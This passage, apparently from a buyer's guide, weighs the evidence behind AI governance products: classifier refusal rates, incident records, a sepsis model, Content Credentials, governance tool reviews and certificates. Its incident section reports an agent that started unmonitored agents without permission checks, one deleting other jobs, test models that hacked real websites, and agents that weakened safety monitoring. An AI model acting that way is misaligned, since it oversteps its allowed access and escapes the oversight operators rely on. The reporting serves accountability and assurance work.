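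Cunningham and colleagues call this system "production-grade", and they tested it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. But this was a shadow run, so the 0.05% is the share of queries the system would have refused. In an appendix, they say the refusal rates come from each version's first week on production traffic, which doesn't quite match the month-long run in the main text. They don't say how many exchanges the test covered.

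Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is less precise than the paper. It calls the shadow run "one month of deployment" and presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, although the paper describes it as a share of all queries. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system. That compares the 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase over an unguarded model in the sample of 5,000, which used different traffic and different rules. The paper's production figure for the older design was 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final version would refuse slightly more queries than the two before it. Its main improvement is that it uses about one-fortieth of the compute the second version needed.

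These figures are good evidence of how much computing the safeguard uses and how much it annoys users. Refusal rates can't show how much dangerous content got through in live use, because a classifier that flagged 0.05% of queries at random would have the same rate.

Figures for one model also don't carry over to others. A customer who had read only about the 0.05% on Sonnet 4.5 would not have expected what happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged the model capable of giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Blocked requests went to the less capable Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw harmless requests trigger the safeguard and some sessions stop midway. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update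 in August cut switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's testing, but without the starting number, a reader can't work out how many remain.

### Eleven months with the filters off

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even perfect classifiers become useless if someone configures them wrongly. This had already happened at Anthropic, as *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes, citing the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges.

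The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so anyone who counted flagged events from these platforms would have found none. The December shadow run took place during the same eleven months, and its refusal rate could be accurate for the traffic it covered.

To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message sent on the platforms in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack the model to find weaknesses, and 62 came from elsewhere. This search was far more thorough than a random sample, and it suggests that serious misuse was rare, though exactly how rare depends on how many cases Claude Sonnet 5 missed. A better routine check would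 have been to send a harmless test phrase through every platform each day and raise an alarm if the classifier failed to respond.

### Incident records

Anthropic's disclosure illustrates why a buyer should ask for incident records as well as performance figures. Performance figures cover the conditions someone chose to measure, but incidents often happen outside those conditions. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in real use.

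The most useful part of a record is often its account of how people discovered a problem. Anthropic's August report also describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with sensitive resources. The agent started more agents without the usual permission checks, nobody was monitoring them, and one deleted many other jobs. Staff discovered the agents because of the damage. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

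The three incidents among Anthropic's 141,006 test runs went unnoticed for a different reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A random check of 0.2% of the runs would have had only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the three.

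Incident records are poor evidence for comparing companies, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will seem to have more problems. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after the August report, partly because the company had disclosed a lot that it could have kept quiet. If a vendor has had customers for two years and has recorded no incidents, a buyer should ask how it looks for them.

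### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

An older case from medicine shows how far a product's results in use can fall below its vendor's figures. Epic, a US company that makes patient-record software, offered a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021. That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital.

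The researchers measured the chance that Epic's sepsis model would give a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Wide adoption of the model had not revealed these problems.

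Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. That's a fair point about how hospitals should install the model, but it also means that Epic's figures didn't apply to hospitals that skipped this step. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

In a 2024 follow-up, Michigan researchers found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. When they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. Some of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from signs that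 doctors already suspected sepsis. Hospitals buy early-warning systems to learn something their doctors don't yet know, so an evaluation should leave out scores from after doctors suspect sepsis.

Even so, the model may have helped some patients. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, staff and an emergency department pharmacist received the model's warnings for one group. That group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others. A mediocre predictor can be useful if the hospital has someone ready to act on its warnings, which matters as much as the model's accuracy. The trial doesn't contradict the Michigan study, which tested whether the scores were accurate on its wards, because MetroHealth tested whether warnings plus a pharmacist sped up treatment in its emergency department.

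### Content Credentials and the platforms that drop them

Some products fail in the field because they depend on companies that don't cooperate. Content Credentials is a published technical standard for marking media. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches to a file a signed record of how it was made or changed. Altering the record breaks the signature, so software can detect tampering. Large technology companies support the standard, and supporters present it as a way for the public to recognise AI-generated images and video.

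For Content Credentials to work, the record has to get from the generator to the viewer's screen. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and they had to click on the description to see it. The same month, the publication *Indicator* reported a larger audit, in which it published 516 AI-generated posts across several platforms. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them.

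The *Post*'s test used a single video, but this is less of a weakness than it would be in a test of a language model. Platforms process uploads automatically, so a file that loses its record once will probably lose it again until the platform changes its software. The audit is weaker evidence about Content Credentials because it covered labels of any kind.

Neither test found a fault in the cryptography. The standard can work as specified and still leave viewers uninformed, because a platform can remove the record or keep it without displaying it. A company that sells software for attaching credentials can fairly claim that its files carry valid ones. It would need test results from the platforms where people watch a video to claim that viewers will know where the video came from, and those tests would need to be repeated as the platforms change.

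### What "validated deployment" means

The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses "validated deployment" to mean a way of deciding what an AI agent may do, which is different from production validation despite the similar name. The Consensus is a statement of research priorities for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents lists validated deployment among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

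Under this principle, the tests an agent must pass depend on how independently it acts, how sensitive its field of work is and how much it can do. An agent that drafts payments for a person to send would face lighter requirements than one that sends them itself. The organisation also needs criteria for first releasing the agent, updating it and withdrawing it. Developers build the test environments, the organisations that use the agent decide how much autonomy to give it, and outside evaluators check independently, under realistic conditions, whether it meets the criteria.

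A bank could apply this by first letting its agent send payments of up to 1,000 dollars without manual approval. It might raise the limit after three months if its auditors find no unapproved payments above that limit, and return to manual approval if they find one or if the supplier replaces the model. The companion report calls for reassessing the agent while it operates rather than approving it once. A separate principle, *runtime assurance*, is that monitoring should check whether a running agent still has the properties its tests established, without relying on the agent's own reports.

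The contributors acknowledge that there are fewer established technical practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages. They don't set a pass mark, so two banks could follow the principle with very different limits. If a vendor says its product has gone through "validated deployment", a buyer can ask to see the release criteria, the results against them, and the conditions under which the vendor would withdraw the product from use.

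## How much evidence do existing governance tools have?

Most published governance tools come with much less evidence than the sepsis model or the constitutional classifiers. Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found evidence that someone had checked the usability or effectiveness of 82 of them (36.3%). That share is generous, because they counted hypothetical case studies and tests of code as well as pilots and reports from real use.

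### What the 36.3% includes

The researchers searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of academic papers, for phrases such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing", and collected the top 100 results for each. This gave them 1,313 different papers, of which 416 remained after they removed those on unrelated subjects, such as using AI to audit company accounts. They also went through the tools listed in five earlier reviews. To qualify, a tool had to offer something concrete, such as code or a questionnaire, for an identifiable role or stage of AI development. They excluded general statements of principle and very narrow tools, such as those made for a single organisation.

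Two of the researchers independently labelled a small sample to check that they agreed, then divided up the rest. They report close agreement on which roles and stages a tool addressed, but they give no agreement figure for whether a tool had been validated, the label that the 36.3% depends on.

The results also contain a small error. Kuehnert and colleagues write that 151 of the 226 tools, or 63.7%, lacked validation, but 151 and the other 82 add up to 233. The correct number is probably 144, which fits both the total and the percentage.

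Some of the 82 passed on thin evidence. A reference architecture for trustworthy AI qualified through a test of code, which engineers would normally call verification. Another that passed was Model Cards, a template for short documents that describe an AI model's purpose and performance. Its creators illustrated it with two hypothetical case studies. They intended the cards to serve the people a model affects, among others, but later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led to other harms being overlooked. A hypothetical case study is unlikely to reveal such a problem, because its author decides what the imaginary readers notice.

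The count could also be too low, because a tool counted as validated only if its own documentation mentioned a check. Later studies by outsiders didn't count. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that busy organisations rarely look for such studies. That may be true of a small company downloading a free checklist, but a bank's purchasing team could reasonably be expected to search.

Validated tools are scarcest at the beginning and end of an AI system's life. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and one tool can appear in several rows.

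| Stage of AI development | Validated tools that address it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worth using | 14 (17.1%) |
| Building the statistical model | 49 (59.8%) |
| Testing that the system functions | 39 (47.6%) |
| Deployment | 19 (23.2%) |
| Monitoring | 22 (26.8%) |

An approval gate belongs to the last two rows. But a tool that addresses deployment may not have been tried in a real one, since a hypothetical case study would have been enough to include it in the 19.

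### Small studies of ease of use

Berman and colleagues read a smaller set of evaluations more closely. In late 2022 they listed 243 tools, removed 98 that were unavailable, too abstract or otherwise unsuitable, and picked 27 of the rest for variety. They analysed 37 publications about these 27 tools. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it can show what evaluators usually do, but it can't give reliable percentages for the whole field.

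Most of the evaluations were small usability studies. Nine publications used workshops and seven used worked examples. Others interviewed users or asked them to think aloud while they tried a tool. Only four directly discussed effectiveness, including one that tried a workshop guide in a classroom.

Participants often worked alone on a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. Some evaluators recruited only within the large technology firm where they worked, and others relied on computer science students. Studies of people working alone would miss a problem that Berman and colleagues describe: someone may find it easy to document a dataset during a study, then fail to persuade a manager to allow time for it at work.

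These small studies still give developers useful information. In one, almost half of the participants couldn't correctly explain what a model did from the tool alone. However, ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose, because many responsible AI tools are meant to make developers stop and reconsider. A developer who looked only at usability scores might remove a step that made the tool effective. One publication compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved time but might leave users understanding less, because they explored less.

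### A sound calculation of the wrong thing

Some tools do what their documentation promises but use a method that doesn't suit the task. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined more than 30 governance tools and related documents for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. Most came from governments and international bodies. Eighteen fully met their definition of a governance tool, and seven of those (39%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised.

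Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third, the *four-fifths rule*, comes from US hiring guidelines issued in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning the selection process disadvantages that group. The guidelines allow exceptions for ratios both above and below 0.8, and in 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as a check to use at the start of an investigation.

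Programmers have since turned this rule of thumb into code, and some tools apply it outside hiring and outside the United States. These invented cases show what can go wrong:

| Decision | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at a small firm | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | A gap of two people could easily be chance |
| Jobs at a large firm | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Passes | A gap of 900 people is far too large to be chance |
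| Loans | 950 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 0.84 | Passes | The lender refuses group B four times as often |

The 39% is less bad than it sounds, because it includes tools that only mention a criticised method. Chile's standard terms for buying AI systems mention LIME as something a supplier could use. GAO's accountability framework for AI cites AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that IBM first developed, as one example of guidance. Singapore's AI Verify is a stronger case, since its software includes a plug-in that runs SHAP. A criticised method can still be useful, and even some of SHAP's critics think it can give insight into a model if people apply it correctly.

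Kuehnert and colleagues list AI Fairness 360 among their validated tools, along with Aequitas, another fairness tool that Kaye and Dixon flag for using the 80% threshold. The two reviews don't contradict each other, because tests can show that a program calculates the ratio correctly, but this doesn't help a lender if the ratio is a poor measure of fairness in lending. The criticism of AI Fairness 360 concerns one of its several algorithms, so a bank that uses the toolkit would need to know which one its staff ran.

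### What auditors can do with the tools

A tool that can measure bias accurately changes little if auditors can't get the data it needs or nobody acts on the result. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Nearly half of the tools help auditors choose or manage standards and about 30% analyse a model's performance, but only two help auditors communicate their findings.

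Many of the practitioners adapted existing tools or built their own. Some found the published checklists too vague, and others thought they focused too much on fairness and neglected issues such as privacy. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that the tools often fail to help auditors hold anyone to account. They based this on interviews, mostly with people in North America whom they found through their own contacts, and didn't check how many of the tools had been validated. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reaches a similar conclusion from more than 400 tools, but it too cites 35 practitioners, so it probably describes the same research.

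The reviews also overlap, since Kuehnert and colleagues included the tools that Ojewale and colleagues had collected. They are a poor guide to products for AI agents because Berman and colleagues finished searching in 2022 and Ojewale and colleagues in 2023, before agents were common in business. The 36.3% is therefore not a sound estimate of the chance that a new approval gate has evidence behind it, much less of the chance that the gate works.

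### A catalogue and a clearinghouse

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the largest catalogues of tools for trustworthy AI. Kaye and Dixon found the criticised methods in at least a dozen of its entries and urged the OECD to develop best practices for such catalogues. The OECD has since withdrawn some entries, though not necessarily in response. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, counted 939 entries in the catalogue in July 2025. The catalogue still didn't assess whether the tools were effective, and RAi UK found little evidence that any of them were widely used. RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, which covers Britain and the United States, also reports limited evidence that tools have been formally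 assessed.

Berman and colleagues suggest learning from the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to help schools choose teaching methods. Its reviewers assess the quality of studies of those methods. Suppose a publisher reports that pupils who used its reading course improved by 10%. The reviewers would check whether the other pupils were comparable at the start, whether the weakest pupils dropped out, and whether some switched classes halfway through, whereas a catalogue would simply list the course. They apply the same published standards to every study, so a headteacher can tell a strong result from a weak one without being a statistician.

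A clearinghouse for governance products could ask similar questions about a vendor's claim that its approval gate halved a bank's losses. It would probably have little to review at first. Public money has funded such studies in education for decades, while AI tools have developed with little public oversight. Software may also change during a trial, but Berman and colleagues reply that researchers study schools even though strikes, closures and new policies change them too.

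### Why so few tools have been tested

Good trials are expensive. An outcome such as "teams build fairer systems" is measured per team or company, so researchers need many teams, not just many users. Suppose a company offers six teams and researchers randomly assign a tool to three of them. There are 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three teams with the tool did better than all three without it, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, which only just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Many developers lack the resources even to maintain their tools. RAi UK describes a team that made a toolkit to help small companies meet transparency rules but lacked the capacity to update it as the law and the technology changed.

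Researchers also have trouble getting into companies, which is one reason so many evaluations use mock scenarios or staff from a single employer. Outside auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they often had to explain their plans before a company gave them access to its data, which could compromise the audit. One said that the people who get in are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. If that's common, published results from inside companies will look better than a random sample would.

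Academic publishing can encourage weak evaluations. Berman and colleagues cite earlier criticism of a "usability trap", in which researchers feel they must include a usability experiment to get published, even if it is flawed or doesn't fit their claim. A paper can then have an evaluation section but no evidence that the tool works. Companies may run better tests but keep them private, and they have a reason to do so when the results are bad. Customers don't always ask for evidence either. In 2024 the British government judged that demand for AI assurance was low partly because buyers didn't understand the risks, the rules or the value of assurance.

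Some outcomes are also hard to measure. A form for documenting datasets might be meant to stop developers from training models on unsuitable data. For this to work, the people who made a dataset have to record the right facts, and developers have to read them and change which data they use. Berman and colleagues call such a chain a *theory of change* and recommend testing each link. A developer may read the warning, for example, and still use the dataset because there is no alternative. Researchers can count how many people fill in the form, but there is no agreed way to count unsuitable uses of data.

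These difficulties are much greater for a university team with a free checklist than for a vendor with 50 banks as customers. The vendor has money, access and an outcome that banks already measure in dollars, so cost is a weak excuse if it still has no evidence after two years.

### When is it too early to ask for proof?

Kuehnert and colleagues and Berman and colleagues both want more testing, but they accept that focusing narrowly on it can suppress innovation. In education, critics of fixed "learning outcomes" argue that these ignore differences between subjects and can end up measuring how well pupils take tests. Similarly, if every new governance tool had to improve the same fairness score, developers would build tools to improve that score, and an idea whose benefits nobody can measure yet might never get funding. A trial of an early version may also be wasted if the developer rewrites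 much of the tool before the results arrive.

This is a good reason to publish untested ideas, but not to rely on them. A government that recommends an untested tool to its agencies can't say that a trial would be premature, because people may lose a job or a loan through decisions that the tool was supposed to check. The amount of evidence to expect therefore depends more on how people are about to use the tool than on its age. An old tool that only researchers use may need less testing than a new one that a ministry is about to adopt.

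Another reply is that careful design can partly substitute for testing. Kuehnert and colleagues note that experts built some of the unvalidated tools, and that other developers consulted the people concerned or gave users a way to send feedback. Such work can make a tool more relevant and easier to understand. Microsoft developed its AI Fairness Checklist with practitioners to suit the way they work. Ojewale and colleagues found that many other standards tools lacked this step. They also heard warnings about "participation washing", where an organisation consults people for appearances without paying them fairly or giving them real influence.

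The best example of what this approach can establish is a trial of cards that British researchers created with stakeholders to prompt questions about responsible innovation. Managers at Kainos, a technology company, used the cards on their projects while researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. RAi UK reports that the managers generally liked the cards and found that they prompted teams to ask whether AI was the right choice at all, but worried about the extra time and how clients would react. Although the trial took place during real work, the survey recorded the managers' experience of using the cards, so it can't show whether the systems they built were any safer or fairer.

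Developers who can't afford a trial can still describe what they have done. Kaye and Dixon want every tool to come with the results of any tests and a description of where people should and shouldn't use it. The developer of an early approval gate could do this in two sentences, saying that they have run it on a dozen scripted payments and that nobody should connect it to a real account yet.

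## What do certificates and audit reports prove?

Vendors that publish few test results often offer a certificate or an audit report instead. Either can be useful evidence, but usually for a narrower claim than the buyer assumes. A bank that hears an approval gate is "certified" may think someone tested whether it stops bad payments, when the certifier may only have read the vendor's policies and interviewed its managers.

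A *standard* is a written set of requirements. A *certifier* checks a company or product against the standard and issues a certificate if it passes. An *accreditor*, often a national body such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so an "ISO-certified" vendor has paid another firm to check it. Certifiers also have standards to meet. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement from Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes one for firms that certify how companies manage AI. The new standard adds to an older one for certifiers in general.

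A firm without accreditation can issue certificates that may look as official as those from an accredited firm. A buyer can usually check whether a certifier is accredited by looking it up in the accreditor's public register.

To judge a certificate, a buyer needs to know who checked what, against which requirements, and for what date or period. The table gives these details for six labels that appear on vendors' websites.

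| Label | What somebody checked | Requirements | Date or period | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a named part of a company manages its AI | ISO's standard for AI management systems | Usually three years, with yearly visits | A certifier, preferably an accredited one |
| SOC 2 Type I report | The design of a company's controls | Criteria from the US accountants' institute | One date | An accounting firm |
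| SOC 2 Type II report | The design of the controls and whether they worked | The same criteria | A period of months | An accounting firm |
| FIPS 140 validation | One version of a cryptographic module | A US government standard with four security levels | Normally up to five years | An accredited laboratory, then a government programme |
| "FIPS compliant" | Whatever the vendor has in mind | Supposedly the same standard | Often not stated | Usually the vendor |
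| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | 51 requirements, some of them optional | A year, with repeated tests | An auditor and the company that wrote the requirements |

### A well-run company can sell a poor product

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to manage its AI. A vendor whose approval gate misses half of all fraudulent payments could still meet the standard if it assesses its risks, records the misses, puts someone in charge of fixing them and discusses progress at management meetings. Those habits should improve the gate over time, so the certificate counts modestly in the vendor's favour, but the bank can't learn from it how many fraudulent payments the gate stops today.

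The certificate also has a scope, which the vendor proposes. It might cover the developers in one city and leave out the support staff in another who can change a customer's payment limit.

Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor describes its system and controls, and the firm gives an opinion on them. Suppose one control is that employees who leave lose their access within a day. For a *Type I* report, the auditor checks whether the vendor had a suitable process in place on, say, 30 June. For a *Type II* report, the auditor also picks some of the people who left between January and June and checks when each lost access.

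A Type II report is much better evidence, though the auditor normally checks only a sample. If a vendor changed its code 1,000 times in six months and skipped its own review for 20 of them, an auditor who examined 25 changes at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all 20. The full report lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a buyer can learn far more from it than from the badge on the vendor's website.

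Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents. A bank can still use a SOC 2 report to judge how carefully the vendor runs its own systems, which matters because the gate handles every payment request.

### "FIPS validated" and "FIPS compliant"

An approval gate that signs its log relies on a *cryptographic module*, the hardware or software that does the signing. If the module is *validated* under FIPS 140, an accredited laboratory has tested that version, a government programme has reviewed the results, and the buyer can find the certificate on NIST's public list. If the vendor says only that the module is "compliant", the vendor's claim is usually the only evidence the buyer has.

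A "compliant" module isn't necessarily worse than a validated one, since it might be a validated module with a single bug fixed. But US federal agencies can't rely on it to protect data, because NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection.

Even real validation covers only the module, not the application around it, as the certification researcher Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains in the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026). A gate could therefore use a validated module to sign a record of an approval that nobody gave.

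### How certificates age

Bakhtina's team has mostly studied Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. The vendor lists its security claims in a document called the *Security Target*, often following a template for that type of product. An accredited laboratory then evaluates one version of the product, in one configuration, against those claims. A product that passes meets its vendor's claims within the scope the vendor defined.

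A 2024 analysis matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smartcards, about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. That is a share of vulnerabilities, not of certified products, and it gives no comparison with uncertified products, which may well have had more flaws. The laboratory probably missed some of the later flaws during the evaluation, and updates may have introduced others. Someone who read only the certificate wouldn't have known about any of them.

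Bakhtina suggests that a purchasing manager spend the first hour with a certification document looking for the exact product name and version, the assurance level and the threats it covers, the configuration the laboratory evaluated, and what the vendor declared out of scope. The manager then has to check elsewhere whether the certificate is still active and what has changed since.

A product can also become less secure without changing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December 2026 the US government repeated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". But if researchers break a widely used algorithm, every module that relies on it will be weaker from that day, whatever version and security level its certificate lists.

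### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 to testing what an agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, launched it in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC replied to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explains how the scheme works and reproduces its requirements.

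The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements. Some concern documents, such as a plan for what to do if the agent leaks data. Six call for outsiders to test the agent about every three months. These testers try to trick the agent, get harmful or off-topic answers from it, make it invent facts, trigger risks specific to the customer, and get it to misuse its tools. In AIUC's example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund, the vendor supplies its settings, transaction limits and records, and a tester tries actions the agent shouldn't be able to take.

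A bank should read the list closely, because human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control in that example. An agent could apparently earn the certificate without requiring such approval. The requirements to flag risky outputs for a person and to let people intervene in real time are also optional. A vendor may "implement or document" its safeguards to meet the two requirements on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so documentation alone might be enough. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing supports this part of a certificate.

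AIUC accredits the auditors who examine the vendor's controls, reviews their material, runs the recurring technical tests itself and issues the certificate. AIUC observed the US accounting firm Sensiba's audit of Cresta, a customer service company, before giving Sensiba full accreditation in November, according to the firm's press release (Sensiba, 2026). BSI, an established certifier, also offers the audit of a company's policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

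Zeltser's main objection is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and whose generous ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business will have to pay if a certified agent causes losses. This does give AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the incentive is weaker when a vendor buys only the certificate, or when the people harmed never find out why and so no claim follows.

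In October 2026 AIUC also partnered with the AICPA. The two organisations call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's involvement should make the scheme more familiar to auditors and buyers, but it doesn't by itself put AIUC under an outside accreditor. Sensiba's November release still names AIUC as the accrediting body.

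AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, and writes that a provider's certificate doesn't show that an agent is properly configured at a particular financial institution. For example, if the auditor tested an agent that could only read invoices, and a bank lets the same agent pay them, the audit covered a much less dangerous system than the one the bank uses.

### When the supplier changes the model

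An update can leave a certificate formally valid but much less informative. The effect depends on what the assessor checked. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might hardly be affected, because it covers how the company manages changes, including model updates. A Type II report for January to June remains accurate for those months. If a vendor changes a cryptographic module, it must be validated again, so a buyer may have to choose between a validated version with a known bug and a fixed version still awaiting validation.

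Certificates for agents are the hardest to keep current. If an AIUC-1 tester finishes on Monday and the vendor changes the model on Tuesday, the new version could run for nearly three months before the next scheduled test. A buyer can ask when the latest test took place and which model version it covered, then check whether that version is still running.

AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent when its model, instructions, tools, permissions, approval thresholds or customers change, among other things. It prefers reassessing only the affected parts if someone can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. After a change of model, for example, the bank could repeat the tests of payments and hidden instructions without auditing the vendor's office security again. This seems sensible, although it can be hard to show which parts of a system that uses a language model are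 unaffected by a change.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, so a certificate might last only a week. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor settings for changes.

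### The EU's conformity assessment is often a self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. Before selling such software, the provider must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

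For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself, under a procedure called *internal control*. Fortune (2026), however, describes the assessment as external and gives loan underwriting as an example. An outside assessor, known as a *notified body*, is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A company that calls its credit-scoring software "EU AI Act certified" may therefore have certified itself. The approval gate probably isn't high-risk, because holding suspicious supplier payments isn't on the Act's list.

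The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. If a lender's software supplier advertises conformity in December 2026, a year before the duties would apply, it is worth asking what criteria it assessed itself against.

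Providers should eventually be able to rely on *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a provider that follows one meets the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for writing these standards, which was one reason for the postponement. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a provider this presumption, so a company with that certificate still has to show that each high-risk product meets the Act. It also has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the product, except for planned changes to systems that keep learning after release.

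### The Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report is reliable only if the auditor actually did the tests it describes. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a US startup that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents, of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests. DeepDelver's *Delve* also alleged that the company produced the auditors' conclusions itself for willing audit firms to sign.

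The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of clients' reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, with the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports stated the auditor's conclusion in identical words, including a sentence with a missing word.

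Auditors use standard forms for their opinions, and a typing error in a template will turn up in every document made from it, so identical wording is fairly weak evidence. It is more suspicious that none of the 259 audits found a problem serious enough to change the conclusion. If one ordinary audit in 50 would find such a problem, the chance that 259 unrelated audits would all find none is about 0.5%. There could be an innocent explanation, for instance if the software held clients back until they were ready to pass.

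The more serious allegations are that someone generated conclusions before the observation periods had ended and marked controls as effective although evidence for them was missing. The use of a template could not explain either. An auditor can't know in April whether a control will keep working until June. Investigators could check the timing fairly easily by comparing the dates on the drafts with the periods in the reports.

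Delve denies the allegations and says that independent auditors issue the audit reports, not Delve. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that in April the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, taken internal data and misrepresented it. He also said that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", apologised to customers, and offered them free re-audits from a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company.

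The apology and Y Combinator's decision do not prove that the reports were false. The accounts from March and April contain accusations and a denial, but no ruling from a court or regulator. Even so, customers of a company that holds one of these reports may no longer accept it. A new audit by a firm those customers trust would help the company more than arguing about who wrote the old report.

Whoever is right about Delve, buyers can contact the audit firm to confirm that it issued the report and holds a licence. They can also check the description of the tests for details specific to this vendor, such as the name of its database or the number of employees who left. If everything in the report would still be true with another company's name in place of the vendor's, the report isn't much use as evidence.

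### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

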